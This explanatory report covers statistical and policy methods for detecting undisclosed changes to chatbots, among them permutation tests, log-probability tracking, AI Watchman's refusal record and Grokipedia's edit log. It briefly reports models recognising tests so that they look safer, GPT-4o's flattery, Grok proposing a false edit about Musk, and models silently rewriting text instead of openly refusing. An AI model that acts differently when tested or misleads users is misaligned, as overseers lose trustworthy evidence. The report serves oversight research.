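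A complete attestation system might have caught only some of the faults in Claude in August 2025. It could have revealed that some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were reaching servers with the wrong configuration, if the servers' measurements had included their configuration. It would not have exposed the compiler error that made Claude miss the most probable token, because Anthropic had installed that software on purpose and its hash would have matched the public list.

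## Can outsiders detect a change that was not announced?

Hashes and attestation depend on the provider's cooperation. Without it, outsiders can still send a service the same prompts on two dates and check whether one unchanged model could plausibly have given both sets of answers. Researchers have made such tests very cheap since 2024, and the tests have found dozens of changes that providers did not explain.

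### Could one model have given both sets of answers?

Answers from a single version of a chatbot vary, so researchers compare answers from two dates using a *hypothesis test*. They assume the model is the same on both dates unless the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

A common way to check whether a difference could be due to chance is a *permutation test*. The tester measures the distance between the old and new answers as a single number, then shuffles all the answers together, splits them into two random groups and measures the distance again, perhaps a thousand times. If the model has not changed, the real split by date should look like any of the random ones. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits are at least as far apart as the real one, the *p-value* is 0.01.

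A test can raise a *false alarm* by reporting a change when the model stayed the same, or it can fail to report a real change, which is a *missed change*. Testers set the false-alarm rate by choosing how low the p-value must be to report a change, often below 0.05 or 0.01. A stricter limit leads to more missed changes unless testers also collect more answers. The share of real changes that a test detects is its *power*.

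False alarms add up when a test runs continuously. Someone who checked an unchanged service every hour with a significance threshold of 0.05 would get about one false alarm a day. Continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold, or a method that combines evidence from several checks.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared passages of ordinary text. In their main setup, the tester sends 25 prompts that ask the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects about ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. The similarity of two continuations is the number of positions where they have the same token. The distance between the old and new samples is then:

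*average similarity of two old answers + average similarity of two new answers − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new answer*

The maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between a chatbot's old and new answers. Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new answer also match at 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and a permutation test shows whether chance could explain it.

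Counting matching positions is a compromise between looking for exact duplicates and marking answers right or wrong. Long answers are almost never identical, so a test for exact duplicates would find none in a small sample. Marking answers right or wrong would discard too much information, because a model can change a lot and remain equally accurate.

In trials on five open models with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in the text so the provider can recognize it later). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It could also detect further training on program code using prompts from Wikipedia, so a tester does not have to match the prompts to the subject of the change.

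Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints*, each of which is one model offered by one company. The endpoints came from nine companies that were hosting Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the original models for comparison. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave measurably different answers from the originals. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. According to the paper, the team did not share the results with the company before publication.

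This audit compared each host with Meta's published weights, so it did not measure change over time. To measure that, a tester compares new answers with saved ones. For closed models such as GPT or Claude, saved answers are the only possible reference, and somebody has to collect them before the change.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some APIs also report how probable the model considered the top 5 to 20 candidates for each token, expressed as logarithms. These *log probabilities* contain much more information than the text. If the favorite slips from 80% to 75%, the answer may well be the same, but the number will have moved. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this:

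1. Send the letter "x", ask for one token of output with its log probabilities, and repeat this several times on each date.
2. For every token that appears in any of the lists, calculate its average log probability on each date. If a list omits the token, use the lowest value in that list.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and average these differences over all tokens.
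4. Run a permutation test on the result.

For example, if the log probability of "Hello" moves from −0.2 to −0.5 and that of "Hi" from −1.8 to −1.2, the differences are 0.3 and 0.6, and the statistic is their mean, 0.45. The test needs averages because batching and rounding make the log probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests.

A prompt of one letter is enough because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts its reply to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. In trials, the method could detect a single step of training on a single example, a change users would be unlikely to notice.

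### Prompts with two tied answers

Most endpoints do not report probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieved nearly the same sensitivity from the output text alone by using what they call *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

The method depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The model gives each token a raw score. If there are only two serious candidates and one leads by *d*, its probability at temperature *T* is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). When the two are tied, each has a probability of 50% at any temperature. If a tiny update then gives one of them a lead of 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises to only 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of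 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a tester who used to get an even mix of two answers now gets the same one nearly every time. If one token had been well ahead before the update, there would have been no visible difference at low temperature.

Exact ties between a model's most likely next tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and batching make them common enough for testers to find border inputs, the prompts that produce these ties, by trial and error. Testers send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

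For each of five such prompts, the tester records 50 answers as a reference and then collects three at every later check. Even if nothing has changed, when two tokens are tied, all three answers will be the same one time in four, so a single prompt would often cause a false alarm. The researchers reduced this risk by averaging over the five prompts and, when they monitored real services, by counting only shifts that lasted at least four days.

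### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues compared methods by testing them on altered copies of small open models, with changes ranging from barely detectable to drastic. The accuracy score below is the chance that a method gives a higher difference score to an altered copy than to a second sample from the original. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The costs are for monitoring one endpoint hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

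| Method | What the tester collects | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions marked right or wrong | Short answers to 100 questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Up to 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | One token, with probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | One token, three times for each of 5 prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

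The first three results come from the 2025 paper, which used five models, and the last from the 2026 paper, which used nine, so they are only roughly comparable. Log-probability tracking beat the algebra questions by an amount within the margin of error, but it costs over 2,000 times less. Model Equality Testing did better in the 2026 paper, where a version at temperature zero scored 0.88 for $67 a year. None of the models had more than 9 billion weights, and results on altered copies do not show how accurate the methods are on large commercial models.

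Cost can keep outsiders from monitoring chatbots. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before it, and counted a change only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. A rule this strict probably missed many smaller changes.

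Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The companies that host these models can change the precision, the software or the hardware, even though the published weights stay the same. Most of the endpoints in the sample also served open models, which accounts for part of the imbalance. Still, the 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had only one suspected change, in Grok 4, over a combined 9.7 years of observation. The average across all providers was 0.86 per endpoint per year.

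The team asked some of the providers whether they had changed anything. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. All 37 therefore remain suspected changes.

Two other projects did get confirmation of changes they detected. In one, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, according to which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B, on 29 January 2026. Together had announced the switch, but customers who missed the announcement could keep requesting the old model by name and receive answers from the new one. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine as long as providers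 disclose them, so that customers can check their own uses.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and accumulates evidence before it reports a change. A public website, Stability Arena, lists the changes it detects. In December 2025 the monitor reported a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. A month earlier, the monitor had found the model Kimi K2 completely stable on the service run by its developer, Moonshot, while the same model hosted by DeepInfra seemed to change at nearly every check.

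### Which changes matter?

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. New weights, new hardware and a new system prompt can all trigger the same alarm. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test to detect resellers that secretly substitute cheaper models. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compares how often it picks each one. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents, and it worked on recent models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But with some models, even a minor change to the system prompt or settings triggered the alarm. Such alarms are a nuisance when checking for dishonest resellers but useful for a revision history, because a new system prompt also changes what users experience.

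The size of an alarm is a poor guide to the importance of the change behind it. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. For public oversight, missing an important change is worse than overreacting to a minor one. If a provider added a filter that blocked only political questions, the reply to "x" would stay the same. If such a filter caused the America.gov chatbot's refusals to answer questions about the 2020 election, log-probability tracking would have missed the change. Chauvin and colleagues see their method as a cheap way to decide when to investigate further. Monitors also need to ask chatbots regularly about the subjects the public cares about, whether or not the alarm has gone off.

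Routine variation in a provider's systems makes small changes harder to interpret. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one prompt with fixed settings 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, and recorded the system fingerprint that came with each answer. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and even dated snapshots had dozens. A developer could never finish repeating all tests at each new fingerprint. Much of this variation may hardly affect answers, since Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in one of the same snapshots, GPT-4o of August 2024, over the second half of 2025.

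Ristea and Mavroudis also point out that outside tests can only give a probability that a model has not changed. A provider that recognized the test prompts could adjust a new version to answer them exactly as the old one did. Testers can make this harder by keeping some prompts secret and changing them often, but then other people cannot immediately repeat the test.

### Hidden probabilities and chat apps

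In 2025, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers have a reason to withhold them, because researchers have used them to work out confidential details of a model's design. Other restrictions can raise the cost of testing. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though its own API still allowed one. Testing with border inputs doesn't require log probabilities, but the tester has to see the first token the model writes. Two endpoints didn't show it because the service hid the model's reasoning.

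Chat apps are even harder to test because they show no probabilities and have no temperature setting, which rules out the two cheapest methods. Testing the API instead is a poor substitute. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and the closest matching API models, within seconds of each other. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the settings did not reliably close the gap.

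Wang and colleagues have released a tool that operates the chat websites automatically and can monitor them over time, but it is slow. To respect the providers' limits, they sent at most 150 questions in three hours, while a single comparison by Model Equality Testing needs about 250 answers. They also had to disable memory and web search where possible, and start each question in a fresh browser session, so that personalization would not be mistaken for a change in the model.

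### Terms of service and a safe harbor

Testers may also be breaking their contract with the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, forbidding use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict using their services to compete with them, which a company could interpret to cover benchmarking.

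The five broader clauses probably do not apply to a university or newspaper that tracks a chatbot's answers, since neither is building a rival product, but a researcher cannot be certain in advance. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind. According to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case does not show how Anthropic would treat an academic.

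Acceptable-use rules create another risk. Anyone recording how a chatbot's refusals change has to keep asking it questions it should refuse, and providers may treat these as misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension would also leave a permanent gap in a long-running record.

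Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily offer two protections. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

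In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organizations with security researchers, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith testing of AI systems. According to CyberScoop, it builds on a US Justice Department policy that gives legal protection to good-faith security research. The standard is voluntary, so it helps researchers only when they test systems from companies that adopt it.

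Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking that would not depend on each company's consent. It would cover governance, auditing and academic research. They suggest it could require testers to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a fixed period. These conditions might exclude some of the people most likely to notice a change, such as reporters at a commercial newspaper or a business checking the chatbot it depends on. A safe harbor for monitoring would also work better if testers could notify the provider afterward, because a provider notified in advance could look out for their prompts.

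## Can changed answers be shown as Wikipedia shows edits?

A monitor can raise an alarm when a chatbot changes, but it doesn't show how the answers differ. Wikipedia shows readers exactly what each edit changed. A chatbot has no article text to compare, so a similar public record would have to compare samples of its answers.

### What Wikipedia stores

Whenever someone saves an edit, Wikipedia stores the result as a new revision of the article. Each revision has its own number, shown as "oldid" in the web address (Reagle, *Wikipedia Links and Diffs*), so people can link to the exact version they read. The article's history lists the time of each revision, the editor who made it and usually a one-line edit summary.

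Wikipedia readers can compare any two revisions of an article in a diff, which puts the older text on the left and the newer text on the right, lines up matching passages, and highlights the words that editors added or removed. To find out when a sentence entered a long article, a reader can look for it in the versions one third and two thirds of the way through the history, work out which third it was added in, and repeat the process within that third. In a history of 1,000 revisions, this takes about seven rounds.

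An editor who disagrees with an edit can undo it without losing later edits, unless those changed the same passage. Undoing adds a new revision, so the rejected text stays in the history.

Some text, such as private addresses or libel, is too harmful to leave in public view. Wikipedia's *Oversight/FAQ* describes two ways to hide it. After a *revision deletion*, only administrators and a few other trusted groups can read the text. *Suppression* hides it from ordinary administrators as well. In both cases, the public history still lists the revision, so readers know that something is missing.

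### What a chatbot lacks

Most of these features have a rough equivalent for chatbots:

| Wikipedia | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of each revision | Saved answers to a list of questions | Nobody can ask every question |
| Revision number | Identifiers for the snapshot, prompt, filters and routing rules | Providers publish only some of them |
| Edit summary | A changelog entry | It may be vague, late or missing |
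| Diff | Old and new answers side by side | The answers also differ by chance |
| Undo | A return to an earlier version | It reverses every change in the update |
| Hidden revision | An entry without the text of a dangerous answer | Somebody has to decide what to hide |

The number of possible questions is practically unlimited. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

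Everyone who reads a given Wikipedia revision sees the same text, but a chatbot's answers to the same question vary with chance, its memory of earlier conversations and the interface. For example, Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that the chat websites of major commercial models consistently moderated content more strictly than the APIs did.

An edit on Wikipedia usually changes one article. A new sentence in a system prompt can change the answers to thousands of questions, and new weights can slightly change almost all of them. Showing every old answer beside its new one would make the important differences hard to find, so the record also needs a way to summarize the changes.

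Undoing a change is also less precise than on Wikipedia. A provider can delete one sentence from a system prompt, but it has no comparable way to remove one learned behavior from a model's weights. To stop GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of the model, which also undid the update's other changes.

Wikipedia's way of hiding text would work well for chatbots. If an old version gave usable instructions for making a weapon, the record could show that it answered 14 times out of 20, but only approved reviewers could read the answers. The public would still see that the chatbot's behavior had changed.

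### Grokipedia's unreliable edit log

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, consists of stored articles, so it could have an edit history as good as Wikipedia's. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched it on 27 October 2025. Users can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

At first, Grokipedia's readers could not see past edits, PolitiFact reported in November 2025. The next version, 0.2, added a log that listed each suggestion, its time, and Grok's decision and reasoning, according to The Verge's *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, from December 2025. The log did not show where the article had changed, and readers had to scroll through it in a small window and could not sort the entries.

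Even this limited log was useful to outsiders. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, analyzed the suggestions, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that more than three quarters now came from Grok. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. On 31 January 2026, it suggested adding to the article on Musk that he had never been mentioned in the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although a batch of files released the day before mentioned him several times. Outsiders would probably not have learned of this suggestion without a public log.

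The log later became unreliable. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) compared the Tow Center's saved data with the live site and found that many edits once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected. Each suggestion was attached to a passage. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles on 14 March, after which the software could no longer find many of these passages and marked the suggestions as rejected. On the page on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include their content.

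DiResta and Robertson also examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April. The main text was unchanged in all of the about 480 articles that had archived copies from before and after 24 April. By then the site's public feed of edits had also stopped working, and xAI had not announced a halt.

Grokipedia has since resumed editing. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was checking articles and processing suggestions again. A day later, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported that version 0.3 had a redesigned page for live edits. For Grok's decisions before March, the Tow Center's copy is still a more reliable source than the site's own log.

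Wikipedia avoids the March problem because it stores whole revisions and calculates the diff when a reader asks for one. Rewriting an article cannot change earlier revisions. A chatbot record should likewise keep every answer in full and let anyone recalculate labels such as "refused".

### A diff made from samples

The same diff software would be of little use on two chatbot answers. It would highlight most of the words even if both answers came from the same version and meant the same thing. A more useful comparison asks whether the chatbot now gives a certain *kind* of answer more or less often:

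1. Choose a *question set*, a fixed list of prompts that testers put to every version in exactly the same words.
2. Ask each version every question several times, each time in a new conversation, and save the complete answers.
3. Sort the answers into categories chosen beforehand, such as "names the winner", "names someone else" and "declines". Another model can do most of the sorting.
4. For each question, test whether the old and new counts differ by more than chance would explain.
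5. Make the test stricter to allow for the number of questions.
6. Publish the counts for every question, with examples of the answers.

Suppose the set has 1,000 questions and testers ask each one 20 times. An entry for one of them could look like this, with invented answers:

| Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Names the winner | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
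| Declines | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Typical answer | "Joe Biden won the election." | "I can't discuss past elections." |

*Fisher's exact test* works like a permutation test, but calculates the p-value exactly instead of estimating it from many shuffles. Of the 40 answers, 28 name the winner. If someone dealt all 40 at random into two piles of 20, those 28 would split at least as unevenly as 20 and 8 about 45 times in a million, so the p-value is 0.000045.

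If the counts had been 18 and 9, the p-value would have been 0.006. That would be convincing for a single question, but with 1,000 questions, a threshold of 0.05 could produce up to 50 false alarms on average even if the chatbot had not changed. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole comparison at or below 5%.

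| Old version | New version | p-value | Below 0.05? | Below 0.00005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.006 | Yes | No |
| 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.00015 | Yes | No |
| 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.000045 | Yes | Yes |
| 36 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 0.00003 | Yes | Yes |

With 20 answers per version, the corrected test would miss a drop from answering a question 90% of the time to answering it 45% of the time. People who depend on that answer would want to know. Asking each question 40 times per version would usually bring a change of this size near or past the threshold, but it would double the number of queries for all 1,000 questions.

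Testers could collect fewer answers by working in two rounds. They could ask every question 20 times, pick out those with a p-value below 0.05, and collect new answers to those questions from both versions. With 60 such questions, the threshold for the second round would be 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008, and a fall from 36 to 18 out of 40 would easily pass. The second round would need only 4,800 more answers, but the old version would still have to be available.

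Another option is to tolerate some false entries. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is designed to keep false alarms to a chosen share, such as 5%, of the questions it lists. It is more lenient when an update has changed many answers. A fall from 18 to 9 would be listed if at least 115 of the 1,000 questions had p-values that low. This suits a public record fairly well, because readers can check the entries and a few wrong ones would do little harm. A newspaper that plans to accuse a provider of changing one answer should use the stricter correction or collect more answers.

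### The noise floor

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Answers collected within the same hour may not be, since they may come from the same servers under the same load. Testers therefore need to measure the noise floor, which they can do by questioning one version on two different days and comparing the answers as though they came from different versions. If they find many more "changes" than the statistics predict, the test detects changes too readily.

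Kaplan made a similar check in his study of models trained on medical advice. He collected two sets of answers from each of 40 model setups. On questions about self-interest, the difference between the two sets was within the 95% range expected from chance in 38 setups, and about two exceptions would be expected. However, when he ran the unmodified model on different servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points, so a small shift between two versions that run on different machines may come from the machines.

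The model that sorts the answers adds relatively few errors of its own. When Kaplan's grader sorted 600 answers a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. It contributed 2% to 16% of the variation in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models he was testing. He concluded that adding questions would improve precision more than switching to a better grader. The grader's one consistent weakness was that it assigned answers to one of the available categories even when they were based on a misreading of the question.

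A grader's biases largely cancel out if the same grader judges both versions. So when the record's operators replace an outdated grader, they should regrade the old answers with the new one. They can do this only if they have kept the full text.

Kaplan also reports the smallest change he could reliably detect. A public record should do the same for every result of "no change". He used 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. For a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, he could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points. To detect shifts half as large, he would need four times as many questions.

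In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven aspects of behavior and found clear shifts in two. The overall score did not change, so reporting only that score would have hidden both shifts.

### Tokens and cost

Asking 1,000 questions 20 times each produces 20,000 answers per version. If an average question has 50 tokens and an average answer 300, the chatbot reads 1 million tokens and writes 6 million. At $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the answers would cost $61. A grader that reads about 600 tokens per answer, including its instructions, would add roughly $15 at the same prices.

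Providers also charge for the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the reasoning would add 40 million tokens, or $400. Testing the same version twice to find the noise floor would double the total. The comparison would still cost less than $1,000 per version, and the harder work would be choosing good questions and checking the categories.

### Summarizing many changed answers

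Readers need a summary when an update changes 300 of 1,000 answers, but an average score can hide most of the changes, as it did on GPT-4's medical exam. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting two numbers, both calculated by subtracting the new version's error from the old version's error on each question. The average of these differences, μ, shows whether the update helped overall. Their standard deviation, σ, shows how much its effect varied between questions.

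If answers are simply right or wrong, μ is the change in accuracy, and the formula for σ is:

*σ² = share of answers that changed between right and wrong − μ²*

Suppose one update corrects 40 of 1,000 answers and spoils none, so μ is 0.04 and σ is about 0.20. Another corrects 150 and spoils 110, so μ is also 0.04, but σ is about 0.51. Release notes could truthfully describe both as a gain of 4 percentage points. Someone whose software depends on the old answers could adopt the first update safely but should test the second carefully.

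Eyuboglu and colleagues found this pattern in an update to OpenAI's GPT-3 between March and November 2022. They scored answers to 4,470 questions from 0 to 1, with partial credit for matching words. The average score rose by only 0.038, but answers improved on 21.2% of the questions (about 950) and got worse on 14% (about 630). They had one saved answer per version for each question, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

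To describe what had changed, the researchers looked for groups of similar cases in which the two versions performed differently. Their software turned each case into an embedding, grouped cases that were close together and had similar patterns of error, and proposed a short description of each group. People then looked at examples, corrected the descriptions and removed groups that made no sense. For GPT-3, the average score rose by 0.15 on geography questions and fell by 0.05 on basketball questions, though there were only 57 of the latter, too few to rule out chance.

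They had more data for programs that label images, and the results were clearer. Google's image service improved overall between 2020 and 2022, but became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at recognizing people in black-and-white photographs. A newspaper that used it to search old pictures would have been worse off. Across three image services, the researchers found 63 statistically significant drops in accuracy on particular groups of images, after a Bonferroni correction.

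However, the groups explained only 5.3% to 16.7% of the variation in how the image updates affected individual cases. Readers of such a summary would learn some real patterns, but they could not assume that anything outside the listed groups had stayed the same. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore wanted readers to be able to search the underlying cases and add their own groups.

Language models can now do more of the work of comparing answers. An analyst can give a model a batch of old and new answers and ask it to propose a difference, such as "the new version suggests seeing a doctor more often". A grader then checks the proposal against answers that were not in the batch. This check is essential because the model will often propose a difference even when both sets of answers come from the same version. Analysts can measure how often these false differences pass the check by giving the model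 two batches from the same version and counting the proposals that pass.

### AI Watchman: a public record of refusals

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a working system that has several of these features. It tracks what chatbots refuse to say about 421 social and political topics. Of these, 401 come from the Pew Research Center, which runs opinion polls, and 20 from research on censorship in China.

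The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics and recorded the revision number of each, so that later edits would not change the test. About every two weeks, the system sends each article to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to DeepSeek's chatbot, with the instruction "repeat after me:". It also sends DeepSeek the articles in Chinese. If a model declines to repeat the text, the system counts a refusal. A separate weekly test covers the filter that OpenAI offers to developers. On a public website, readers can choose a category, see how its refusal rate has changed, and open individual responses with the Wikipedia revisions that prompted them.

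Between July and September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but rates varied widely by topic. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of the English articles overall but 31% of those on subjects sensitive in China.

The system also recorded shifts that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% on 2 September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication at the time, and Dai and colleagues say the two could be connected, but they have no evidence that they are.

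The percentages make small changes in the counts look large. A topic had at most ten articles, so the rise on Israel means at most four more refusals. For GPT-5, the rise on abortion came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". AI Watchman normally submits each article only once per round, so a few refusals could be chance.

Dai and colleagues therefore submitted four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

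| Article | In the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts with "Abortion", the model avoided repeating the text without openly refusing. The results confirm that GPT-4.1 was refusing these articles in September. They also show that a single attempt can mislead, since no refusal of "Anti-abortion movements" had appeared in the regular rounds. But nobody had made 100 attempts in July, so the size of the change remains uncertain. Dai and colleagues conclude only that refusals on abortion "did likely increase". To measure the change, they would have needed repeated answers collected before anyone knew the subject would matter.

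The researchers also had to change their method partway through. In the first round, the length of the text was a stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals. For results from 15 August onward, the system therefore shortened those articles to 19,000 characters and tried again. Some of these retries worked, so a drop in GPT-4.1's refusal rate around that date could come from the new method. The new method doesn't explain the later rises on Israel and abortion. A public record should mark such changes on its graphs, or include results from both the old and new methods for a while.

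Counting refusals became harder as the models' style changed. AI Watchman identifies refusals by phrases such as "I can't repeat", and the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. The system also does not count responses that do something other than what was asked without saying so. In one test, the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it produced a different one that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 more often offers a summary or a version with passages removed. It may therefore seem more open than GPT-4.1 partly because its ways of not complying are less obvious. Sorting responses into three categories (repeated, changed and refused) would have captured this better than using two.

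Each round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues warn that repeating every request often enough to measure random variation in the answers could cost a hundred times as much, and that long-term funding for such work is scarce. They designed the website to update automatically, but no results after September 2025 seem to have attracted attention. AI Watchman has shown that a small academic team can start a public record, but it has not yet shown that such a team can maintain one for years.

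### Questions that come too late

A Wikipedia reader can look up what an article said in 2010 about a subject that became controversial only last week. Readers of a chatbot record can do this only if somebody asked the right question at the time. Once a provider retires a version, outsiders have only its saved answers. Eyuboglu and colleagues could study the GPT-3 update because another project, HELM, had stored both versions' answers to standard questions. If they had later thought of a better question, the database would not have contained the old version's answer to it.

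Anyone who keeps such a record should therefore start with a broad question set and save more than seems necessary, including any web pages the chatbot used. A question they add later has a history only from that date.

Providers could largely close this gap by keeping retired versions, including their system prompts and filters, and letting approved researchers question them. But they could not restore the web pages the chatbot searched at the time.

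A saved answer may also differ from what ordinary users received, because models can often detect when they are being tested. Kaplan describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests. Comparing an old and a new version may still be sound if both react to tests in the same way. But if only the new version recognizes that the questions are a test, it could look safer in the record even though its answers to users are no safer than before.

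To check for this, Kaplan had two AI judges rate how much each of his questions resembled a test. In his two small models, the most test-like questions showed as much change as the others, but this may not hold for larger models. Questions taken from real conversations, with the users' permission, would be harder to recognize as tests than AI Watchman's, which all consist of "repeat after me" followed by an encyclopedia article.

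## When does the law require a change to be disclosed?

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States do not require providers to tell the public each time they change a chatbot. In the EU, providers must keep their model documentation up to date, but they share most of it only with regulators and business customers. California requires a public report when a company releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. All these laws largely leave out the system prompt, filters and routing rules around the model.

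### European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model, keep the documentation up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The provider must also give separate information to companies that build products on the model. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

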